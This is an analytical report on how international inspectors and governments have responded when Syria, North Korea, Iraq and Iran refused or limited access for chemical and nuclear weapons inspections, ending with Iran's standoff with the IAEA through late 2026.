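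The conditions for ending Syria's penalty were written for a government that knew where its weapons were and chose not to say. The new government has to search for them, and keeping the penalty until it had found everything would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. Ending the penalty before the conditions were met still gives the next state that refuses access a reason to bargain, whatever the text's wording on precedent. Syria still owes the OPCW a full declaration, and inspections continue.

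The prospect of regaining a vote probably did little to secure this cooperation. Syria's new leaders had stronger reasons to help, including their need for foreign money and their wish to expose what Assad had done.

In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Al-Monitor described this as the first such destruction since 2014 (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

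Destroying the weapons quickly makes Syria safer but can also destroy evidence against the people who used them. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, therefore wants inspectors to first document each site, preserve samples, and record everyone who handles the samples. Such a record would also meet Russia's objection to the samples from Ltamenah.

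## North Korea and Iraq: referral, sanctions and force

The chemical weapons inspectors could take away Syria's vote but could not make Assad's government comply. Nuclear inspectors can report a refusal to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. They reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council only asked it to cooperate. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq from the start, and Council members threatened force. Inspectors got in several times, but the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, expecting to find weapons that Iraq no longer had.

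### From a refused visit to the Security Council

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the template described earlier. If a state then refuses a visit, the case can go through these steps:

1. The agency asks for a special inspection. The state can dispute the need for access and go to arbitration.
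2. The Board of Governors can cut the argument short by declaring access "essential and urgent".
3. If the state still refuses, the Board can find it in non-compliance.
4. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board must tell the state to correct any non-compliance, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for supplied equipment back. The agency's members may also suspend the state's rights by a two-thirds vote.
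6. The Security Council decides whether to do anything more.

The Board has 35 members, none with a veto, and a simple majority can find a state in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that a report to the Council should in theory follow automatically, because the Statute says the Board "shall" make one. But the Board must first agree that a breach has occurred, and members who would rather keep talking can delay that decision. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance by June 2022.

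Even after a referral, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. When the Board referred Iran in September 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the move was seen as largely symbolic because China and Russia could block them.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared a small amount of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. It said it had extracted the plutonium in 1990, in a single operation, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre.

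Extracting plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste, and inspectors took samples of both. The proportions of isotopes, or variants of an element, depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. The samples did not match. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). He said there should be two more gloves somewhere, meaning waste that matched the plutonium and plutonium that matched the waste.

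The samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. They couldn't show whether it had left grams undeclared, too little for a weapon, or kilograms.

The agency looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 two officials visited a building at Yongbyon that their hosts said had one storey, and saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs.

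### A refusal and a notice to quit

Blix first asked for an informal visit, because a North Korean minister had invited agency officials to see any site they liked. He thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. When two months of talks produced nothing, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

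North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was using information from a third party. The satellite pictures came from the United States, which had troops in South Korea and had never signed a peace treaty with the North. The government said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands to open one base after another.

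A government in that position could have such fears without hiding any plutonium. But Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets if inspectors could still take samples, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency repeated the offer in April, and North Korea did not take it up. North Korea's failure to accept, the mismatched samples and the newly planted trees together made an innocent explanation hard to believe.

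The Board met in closed session, looked at the satellite pictures and on 25 February declared access essential and urgent. North Korea answered that it was in a "state of semi-war" because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, just over seven weeks after the formal request.

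### The reactor is emptied

On 11 May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but attached no penalty. China, which could have vetoed a penalty, abstained even on this resolution.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. It then claimed a "unique" status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and let inspectors do little more than service their cameras and seals. By December Blix was warning that this limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance. The following month a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing access to the two sites (Hansard, 1994).

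In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. They had hoped to learn whether this was the reactor's original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement, in which case the original load might have supplied plutonium for a bomb. North Korea could still open the waste sites to inspectors later, but it could not restore the evidence lost when it unloaded the fuel.

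The Board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The United States pressed for UN sanctions, although North Korea had warned that it would treat them as "equivalent to an act of war", according to The Daily Beast. According to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*, President Clinton's advisers were briefing him on war plans when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with a possible way to resolve the crisis.

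In *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, Wit, Poneman and Gallucci credit a mixture of pressure and a face-saving way out. They think North Korea had begun to doubt that China would protect it from sanctions, and feared an attack if it expelled the remaining inspectors. All three had worked on the negotiations for the American government, so they have an obvious interest in making the policy look good, but the timing fits their account.

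### The deal that postponed the inspection

The United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework* in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its plutonium extraction plant and the two larger reactors it was building, and to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime.

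North Korea did not have to come into full compliance, which included accepting the disputed inspections, until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. After refusing an inspection that the Board had called urgent, it obtained fuel and a delay of many years.

The American negotiators had faced a choice between immediate limits on future plutonium production and an immediate investigation of past production. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that punishing old violations would have missed the larger danger, since the unfinished plants could have produced up to 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two bombs. Given those numbers, choosing to limit future production looks reasonable, even if it taught North Korea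 that it could gain from refusing inspectors access.

Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze. They made no progress on verifying North Korea's 1992 declaration in 17 rounds of technical talks, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The agency estimated in 2000 that verification would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

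In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days after the test, and more than 13 years after the original referral, the Security Council imposed sanctions on weapons, nuclear equipment and luxury goods. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them in 2009.

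### What the exit clause did to the threat

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons but doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

North Korea's notice of withdrawal did not legally excuse its refusal of access. The IAEA pointed out that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until any withdrawal took effect. Leaving would not have protected North Korea from sanctions either, because the Security Council can impose them on any country it considers a threat to peace, whatever treaties that country has signed.

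The withdrawal clause gave North Korea something to bargain with. Governments that wanted to punish it had to worry about losing the remaining cameras and seals, and about the NPT itself, which would expire unless a conference in 1995 extended it. Wit and colleagues feared that failure in North Korea would badly weaken the treaty just as its members met to vote. Because North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, it could still threaten to leave. When it did leave in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice.

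No country other than North Korea has left the NPT. Most would lose nuclear trade and invite suspicion, or even an attack, so the withdrawal clause is most useful to a government that is already isolated and close to having a bomb. In 2009, the Security Council tried to make leaving less attractive by affirming that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. That would support a later penalty, but it doesn't give inspectors a right to return.

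States still struggle to agree even on criticism of North Korea. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia pushed to delete text about the country's weapons, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference failed, mainly because of disagreement over Iran.

North Korea and Iraq also led the agency to change its own rules. It had mostly checked the material that states declared. After 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed that inspectors must also check whether the declarations were complete, and in 1997 it approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The agency did not demand another special inspection from an unwilling state for at least the next 25 years, so that power, like the chemical weapons challenge inspection, went unused.

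### Four days in a Baghdad car park

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The order had no exit clause, and the trade sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

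Iraq at first tried to hide its nuclear work from inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to stop inspectors from following trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. In September a team led by the American inspector David Kay found documents about a nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials demanded the documents back. When the inspectors refused, the Iraqis held more than 40 of them in the car park for four days.

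The inspectors slept in their vehicles and described the standoff to journalists by satellite telephone. The Security Council demanded their release, and the United States prepared to send more aircraft to the region. Iraq let them leave with the documents after they agreed to make a joint inventory.

Conditions in this case were about as favourable to inspectors as they could be. They already had the evidence, the Council was united, and Iraq had lost a war to the same countries seven months earlier. But in a standoff the next year, inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks before giving up. When Iraq later admitted a team, the team found nothing relevant, and nobody could say what staff had removed in the meantime.

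### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

In 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared banned weapons, without inspectors present and with poor records, which later made it very hard to prove that it had disarmed. For years it denied ever running an offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted the programme in 1995, and handed over a large store of documents after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

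Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes in *Cheater's Dilemma* how each new Iraqi admission exposed an earlier lie and made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials, who had their own reasons to hide things.

The United States further weakened Iraq's incentive to be honest. The Security Council had promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had disarmed, but American officials indicated that sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein ruled. In 1998 Congress passed a law making his removal official policy, as RJISSF, a scholarly review forum, notes. A government has little reason to admit inspectors if it expects the same penalty whether or not it complies.

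### The presidential sites and the bombing

In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors for a time and put Saddam's "presidential sites" off limits, eight compounds with about a thousand buildings between them. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb Iraq.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad on 23 February 1998 in which Iraq promised unrestricted access everywhere, with diplomats accompanying inspectors at the eight presidential sites. This form of managed access protected Iraq's dignity more than its secrets. The Security Council threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq broke its word. Inspectors toured all eight sites within six weeks and found little, which was unsurprising because Iraq had had months of warning.

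Iraq kept to the memorandum for less than six months. In August it stopped inspections of new sites, and at the end of October it ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. Iraq backed down in November, when American bombers were on their way. In December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was obstructing inspectors again. The inspectors left Baghdad, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days.

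Iraq had reopened the sites twice in 1998 under threat of bombing. After the bombing took place, it had little reason to let the inspectors back, so they lost all access for nearly four years. Russia, China and France disliked the attack, which left the Council too divided to insist on their return.

Iraq had long complained of spies, and in early 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Several of the bombed buildings belonged to the forces that protected Saddam. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) relays an officer's claim that after 1995 Iraq blocked only the inspections it considered a direct threat to Saddam. The claim is second-hand and too sweeping to accept as it stands, but it suggests why Iraq might have guarded a palace that contained no weapons.

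### Inspectors return, and the invasion comes anyway

In November 2002, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Blix, who now led UNSCOM's successor, sent inspectors back on 27 November. A week later they entered one of Saddam's Baghdad palaces after waiting only a few minutes.

Blix's teams visited 411 sites in less than four months. They found no stockpiles, but they found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and they began supervising their destruction. The IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

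Iraq still could not account for large quantities of chemical and biological agents it had once made. Blix told the Council in February 2003 that nobody should jump to the conclusion that these existed, but that he couldn't rule it out. American and British leaders largely concluded that they did exist. Blix wanted months more for inspections, but the inspectors had to leave in March, and the invasion began on the 20th.

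The 2003 invasion of Iraq, the largest use of force in this history, came while inspectors had better access than at almost any time since 1991, so it is difficult to call it a punishment for refusing entry. Scholars still disagree about the main motive. According to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), some point to fears about weapons and terrorism, while others think the United States wanted to preserve its dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect cooperation might not have prevented the war.

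### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who led the later part of the search, recounted it in *Finding the Truth*. The group found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that its ability to restart the nuclear programme had decayed since then. American troops found about 5,000 chemical shells and warheads over the years, but these were corroding and dated from before 1991.

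The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reported that Saddam had destroyed his stocks because he feared inspectors would find them. On that account, the inspections had worked, but few people outside Iraq had realised it.

Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, according to the Survey Group's findings quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The group reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But it found no written plan to revive the programmes, and inferred his intentions from weaker evidence, namely what his lieutenants understood him to want.

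Duelfer also told the US Senate that Saddam had deliberately kept his capabilities ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, according to RFE/RL. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had such weapons. Iran would have learned anything Saddam disclosed to the UN, so he had a reason to appear to be hiding weapons even if he had none.

### Was it wrong to assume guilt?

In 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had something to hide. The officials who surrounded Kay's team in the car park were trying to recover proof of a bomb programme. By the time guards were turning inspectors away from the palaces, the stockpiles had gone, but the obstruction looked much the same from outside. People who remembered 1991 understandably but wrongly concluded that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

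Those who suspected Iraq of hiding something were correct. It had old lies to protect, a president who feared assassination and a weakness it did not want Iran to see. Their mistake was to conclude that it was hiding weapons, and then to treat every gap in the records as proof of them.

The belief that Iraq was hiding weapons became nearly impossible to disprove, because the American and British governments took blocked searches as a sign of guilt and empty buildings as a sign of skilful concealment. When inspectors had months of open access in 2002 and 2003 and found no stockpiles, the two governments changed their view very little. They drew the same conclusion from clean inspections as from refusals, so they were no longer using either as evidence.

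The grounds for suspecting North Korea were much stronger than those for suspecting Iraq after 1998, because inspectors had measured a mismatch between North Korea's plutonium and its waste before it refused them access. The case against Iraq relied more on its past conduct, defectors' stories and missing paperwork.

Iraq's missing paperwork need not have prevented inspectors from verifying its disarmament. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and admitted this only in 1993, two years after joining the NPT. It then let inspectors go wherever they asked and opened the operating records of its enrichment plants, and the IAEA was able to check its account of its nuclear material. But South Africa's leaders were ending their country's isolation and wanted people to believe that the weapons were gone, whereas Saddam wanted to convince the UN that he had disarmed while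 keeping Iran in doubt.

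## Iran from 2021 to 2026: a refusal that outlasted every response

Inspectors in Iran had measured most of the uranium that now worries them before they lost track of it, whereas inspectors in Iraq had searched for weapons that no longer existed. Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages between 2021 and 2026, while other governments tried formal criticism, UN sanctions, air strikes and a referral to the Security Council. At the end of November 2026, the IAEA could inspect only one Iranian site, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

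The uranium matters because Iran had enriched some of it to 60%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use uranium at 3% to 5%, and bombs use about 90%. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. No other country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT has built up such a stock, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran denies that it wants a bomb.

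Each row below pairs a step by Iran with what the IAEA or other governments did next. The wars had wider aims than restoring inspections, so not every action in the right column was a punishment for refusing access.

| Date | Iran's step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ends extra monitoring | The IAEA negotiates a temporary deal to keep cameras running. |
| June 2022 | Removes 27 cameras | In November the IAEA Board demands cooperation, by 26 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. |
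| September 2023 | Rejects experienced inspectors | In June 2024 the Board asks Iran to take them back, by 20 to 2 with 12 abstentions. |
| Up to June 2025 | Fails to explain uranium traces | On 12 June the Board finds non-compliance, by 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacks the next day. |
| July 2025 | Suspends cooperation by law | Britain, France and Germany trigger the return of UN sanctions. |
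| September to November 2025 | Gives no account of its enriched uranium | On 20 November the Board demands one, by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Cancels an access agreement and keeps bombed sites closed | On 28 February the United States and Israel start a second war. |
| March to June 2026 | Admits inspectors only to Bushehr | On 10 June the Board calls access "essential and urgent", by 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions. |
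| July to early September 2026 | Admits no inspectors | On 9 September the Board refers Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. |
| Later in September 2026 | Admits inspectors to Bushehr again | The Security Council discusses the referral on 27 October. |

### Fewer cameras and fewer experts

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted unusually close monitoring and tight limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it also cut back the monitoring.

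Iran could legally stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, because it had never ratified the agreement. But it also stopped giving the IAEA early designs for planned nuclear plants, which the agency insists Iran is legally required to provide.

The agency negotiated a temporary arrangement under which cameras would go on recording at places such as the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over if sanctions ended, so inspectors could in principle fill the gap in their knowledge later.

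Saboteurs damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, and for about six months Iran kept the agency from replacing the cameras there. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, a forerunner of its later complaints about leaks. That November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that repeatedly extending the stopgap arrangement was making the record harder to restore, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

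In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran began removing 27 cameras. The agency reinstalled cameras in May 2023 at workshops in Isfahan that make centrifuge parts, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, who Grossi estimated were about a third of the agency's most experienced team for the country. Iran could defend its objection to each inspector under the IAEA's rules, but together the objections deprived the agency of much of its expertise.

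Routine inspections continued. Grossi visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz in November 2024 and told the Board they were under "regular inspections" (IAEA, 2024). Inspectors could still measure the uranium there, but they knew less and less about how many centrifuges Iran was making elsewhere.

### An attack on the day of an inspection

The Board's June 2025 finding concerned the uranium traces, which the agency had been asking about since 2019. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board put off the required report to the Security Council to give Iran more time.

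Iran had just declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began its attack that day, as Davenport recounts in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), and the visit never took place. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

American forces attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the war began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran is right that the agency stopped work first, but the law took effect a week after the bombing ended.

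### How snapback escaped a veto

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions, so they reversed the question. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the procedure now known as snapback worked like this:

1. A country that was still part of the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the old sanctions lifted.
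3. If no such resolution passed, the sanctions returned automatically.

Iran's supporters therefore needed nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes to continue the sanctions relief, and the United States, Britain or France could still veto the resolution. Russia and China could vote for it, but they could not use their own vetoes to keep the relief in place.

Britain, France and Germany began the procedure to restore UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The Europeans thought it inadequate because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites, according to Davenport's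 *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and six old resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran responded by shelving the Cairo agreement. American sanctions had already driven most Western companies out of the country, so the UN measures added less than they would have a decade earlier. The Europeans could also use the threat only once. The Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift the sanctions again, and the United States could veto it, so Iran could not count on relief if it complied.

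Russia and China also deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's business with Iran. Britain replies that the sanctions came back three weeks earlier, which kept the resolution from expiring. Iran argues that the Europeans lost the right to use snapback by not keeping their side of the deal.

The dispute has practical effects because other parts of the sanctions system still need the Council's approval. The system's designers protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the expert panel that monitors the sanctions and helps to enforce them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel, although 11 members supported it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

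### Partial access and a second war

After the first war, Iran let inspectors return to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board in November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). But it still kept them away from the bombed sites and would not say what had happened to its enriched uranium. When the Board demanded an answer on 20 November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement, which it had taken no steps to carry out.

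In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect it. Iran answered that the site had come under illegal attack. The agency also asked to examine the design of the new Isfahan enrichment plant and offered to do so at an office in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed site. The offer resembled managed access, but it led to no visit before the next war.

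Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections once more.

The best chance of restoring access came on 17 June, when the two governments signed a memorandum in Islamabad to end the war. It provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working on the arrangements, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The truce broke down in July before inspectors entered any bombed site. Iran said the United States had broken it, while France blamed Iranian attacks on ships and neighbouring countries.

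In September the Board sent the Security Council the report that it had put off for more than a year. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said they were completing a step that the agency's Statute required (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The next day Russia's envoy said that his country would not let anyone reimpose sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National (2026).

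Russia and China could not stop the Council from meeting on 27 October, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They had lost such a vote in July by 11 to 2, with two abstentions. At the October meeting, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

He still did not have it when the IAEA Board met in November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four Western governments accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

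### Why the inspectors can't just start counting again

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and calculated the rest from what Iran told it and the plants' past output. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains that much, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

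Inspectors normally check such material about once a month. They start with a measured quantity, add what a plant has produced, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. Continuity of knowledge between visits means they don't have to remeasure everything each time.

By November 2026 inspectors had not seen this stock for about 17 months. If Iran opened the tunnels, they could weigh the containers and test their contents. Finding all 440.9 kg would resolve much of the uncertainty, but if they found only 390 kg, the missing 51 kg would be more than enough for one bomb. Iran could say, perhaps truthfully, that the air strikes had broken some containers.

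The uranium is in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air when a container breaks. Inspectors could look for traces in the rubble, but they would struggle to work out how many kilograms had escaped. Iran could therefore attribute any missing uranium to the bombing, and that would be very hard to disprove.

Centrifuges are a bigger problem because inspectors never had a complete inventory to recheck. Since February 2021 they have been unable to check the workshops that make, assemble and test the machines, so they don't know how many exist. If Iran showed them a room full of centrifuges, they could not rule out a second room. Rosemary DiCarlo, a senior UN official, told the Security Council in July 2026 that the agency believed it could not restore its knowledge of centrifuge production and stocks, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

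These two gaps make each other worse. A small amount of missing uranium would matter less if inspectors knew Iran had no spare centrifuges to enrich it.

### Is access impossible?

Iran's main argument is that the attacks have made inspections impossible. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The convention can excuse a state from a duty, at least temporarily, if unforeseen events make the duty impossible or radically change the circumstances. Najafi said that Iran had suspended nothing but could not carry out its obligations during a war that others had started.

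Some of the bombed plants may really be dangerous, with unstable tunnels, unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. But 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities escaped damage in the first war, and Iran had admitted inspectors to undamaged sites before the second war began. It let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026 even though attacks on the site that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

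FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran, says in *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) that Iran allows the Bushehr inspections because Russia insists on them. Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel. Iran can evidently admit inspectors to a site that has been attacked when it has a strong enough reason.

Najafi's claim that Iran has suspended nothing is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025, which suspended cooperation. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. That may overstate the law, since treaties allow for cases where compliance is impossible, but Iran would have to show, for each site, why it cannot admit inspectors.

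Grossi promised not to put inspectors in danger and pointed out that they had worked throughout the war in Ukraine (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). So inspections are possible in wartime, but Ukraine and Iran have different incentives. Ukraine wants the IAEA at its nuclear plants, partly because the agency's presence may discourage attacks. Iran has little reason to expect the same protection after Israel attacked on the day of a planned inspection.

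Grossi also said Iran had indicated that it would not cooperate until it had a broader political agreement. If so, Iran is withholding access as leverage, which suggests that it could grant access.

### Fear of leaks and the demand for condemnation

Iran's fear of leaks is harder to dismiss. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that nothing guaranteed that information from inspections would not help the United States plan more attacks. The United States receives the agency's reports as a member of its Board, and it was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran can have this worry without evidence that any inspector is a spy, though it can point to Iraq, where the United States used UN inspections to eavesdrop.

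The Board made the problem worse in November 2025, when it passed a resolution asking Grossi to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium as well as the quantity. The United States, which had bombed Iran five months earlier, co-sponsored the resolution. The agency could offer to keep precise locations out of its reports, at least while the threat of attack lasts.

Leaked inspection findings would help an attacker less at Isfahan, where the tunnels are already visible in satellite images, but the attacker could still learn whether the uranium had survived and how easily someone could reach it. The argument about danger does not apply to written reports, because Iran could send the agency an account of its uranium without admitting anyone. The argument about leaks still applies, because that account would help someone choose targets.

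Iran also wants the IAEA to condemn the strikes. On 29 November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had no problem with readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war (Rahman's *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

On the day of Israel's first attack, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he recalled IAEA resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful ones as violations of the UN Charter. Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers more directly. Iran can reasonably expect an agency that inspects its plants to object when another member bombs them. But a stronger statement would not make the tunnels safer or stop leaks, so this demand is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections are physically impossible.

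The Board does not need proof of diversion to act, which answers Najafi's remaining complaint that the agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram of nuclear material.

### What force did to the reasons for admitting inspectors

Before June 2025, inspections gave Iran some protection because inspectors could report that its declared uranium was where it should be, which made an attack harder to justify. The first war showed that this protection was weak, and the second began two days after talks that the head of the inspectorate had attended. After that, an Iranian official who favoured admitting inspectors would have struggled to explain what Iran would gain by it.

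The attacks explain only part of the refusal. Iran had restricted monitoring four years before Fordow was bombed, and it let inspectors back into undamaged sites after the first war. It may also benefit from doubt about its uranium, as Saddam Hussein did from doubt about his weapons. Other governments have to consider that Iran may have hidden some of it, and Iran can offer to account for the uranium in exchange for concessions.

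Supporters of the strikes can reply that the strikes were never meant to secure access for inspectors. FDD credits the strikes with preventing Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons and destroying much of its ability to enrich uranium. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. If the uranium stays buried and Iran has no hidden plant, Iran may be further from a bomb than it was when inspectors visited regularly. But without inspections, the governments that ordered the strikes can't be sure that either condition holds.

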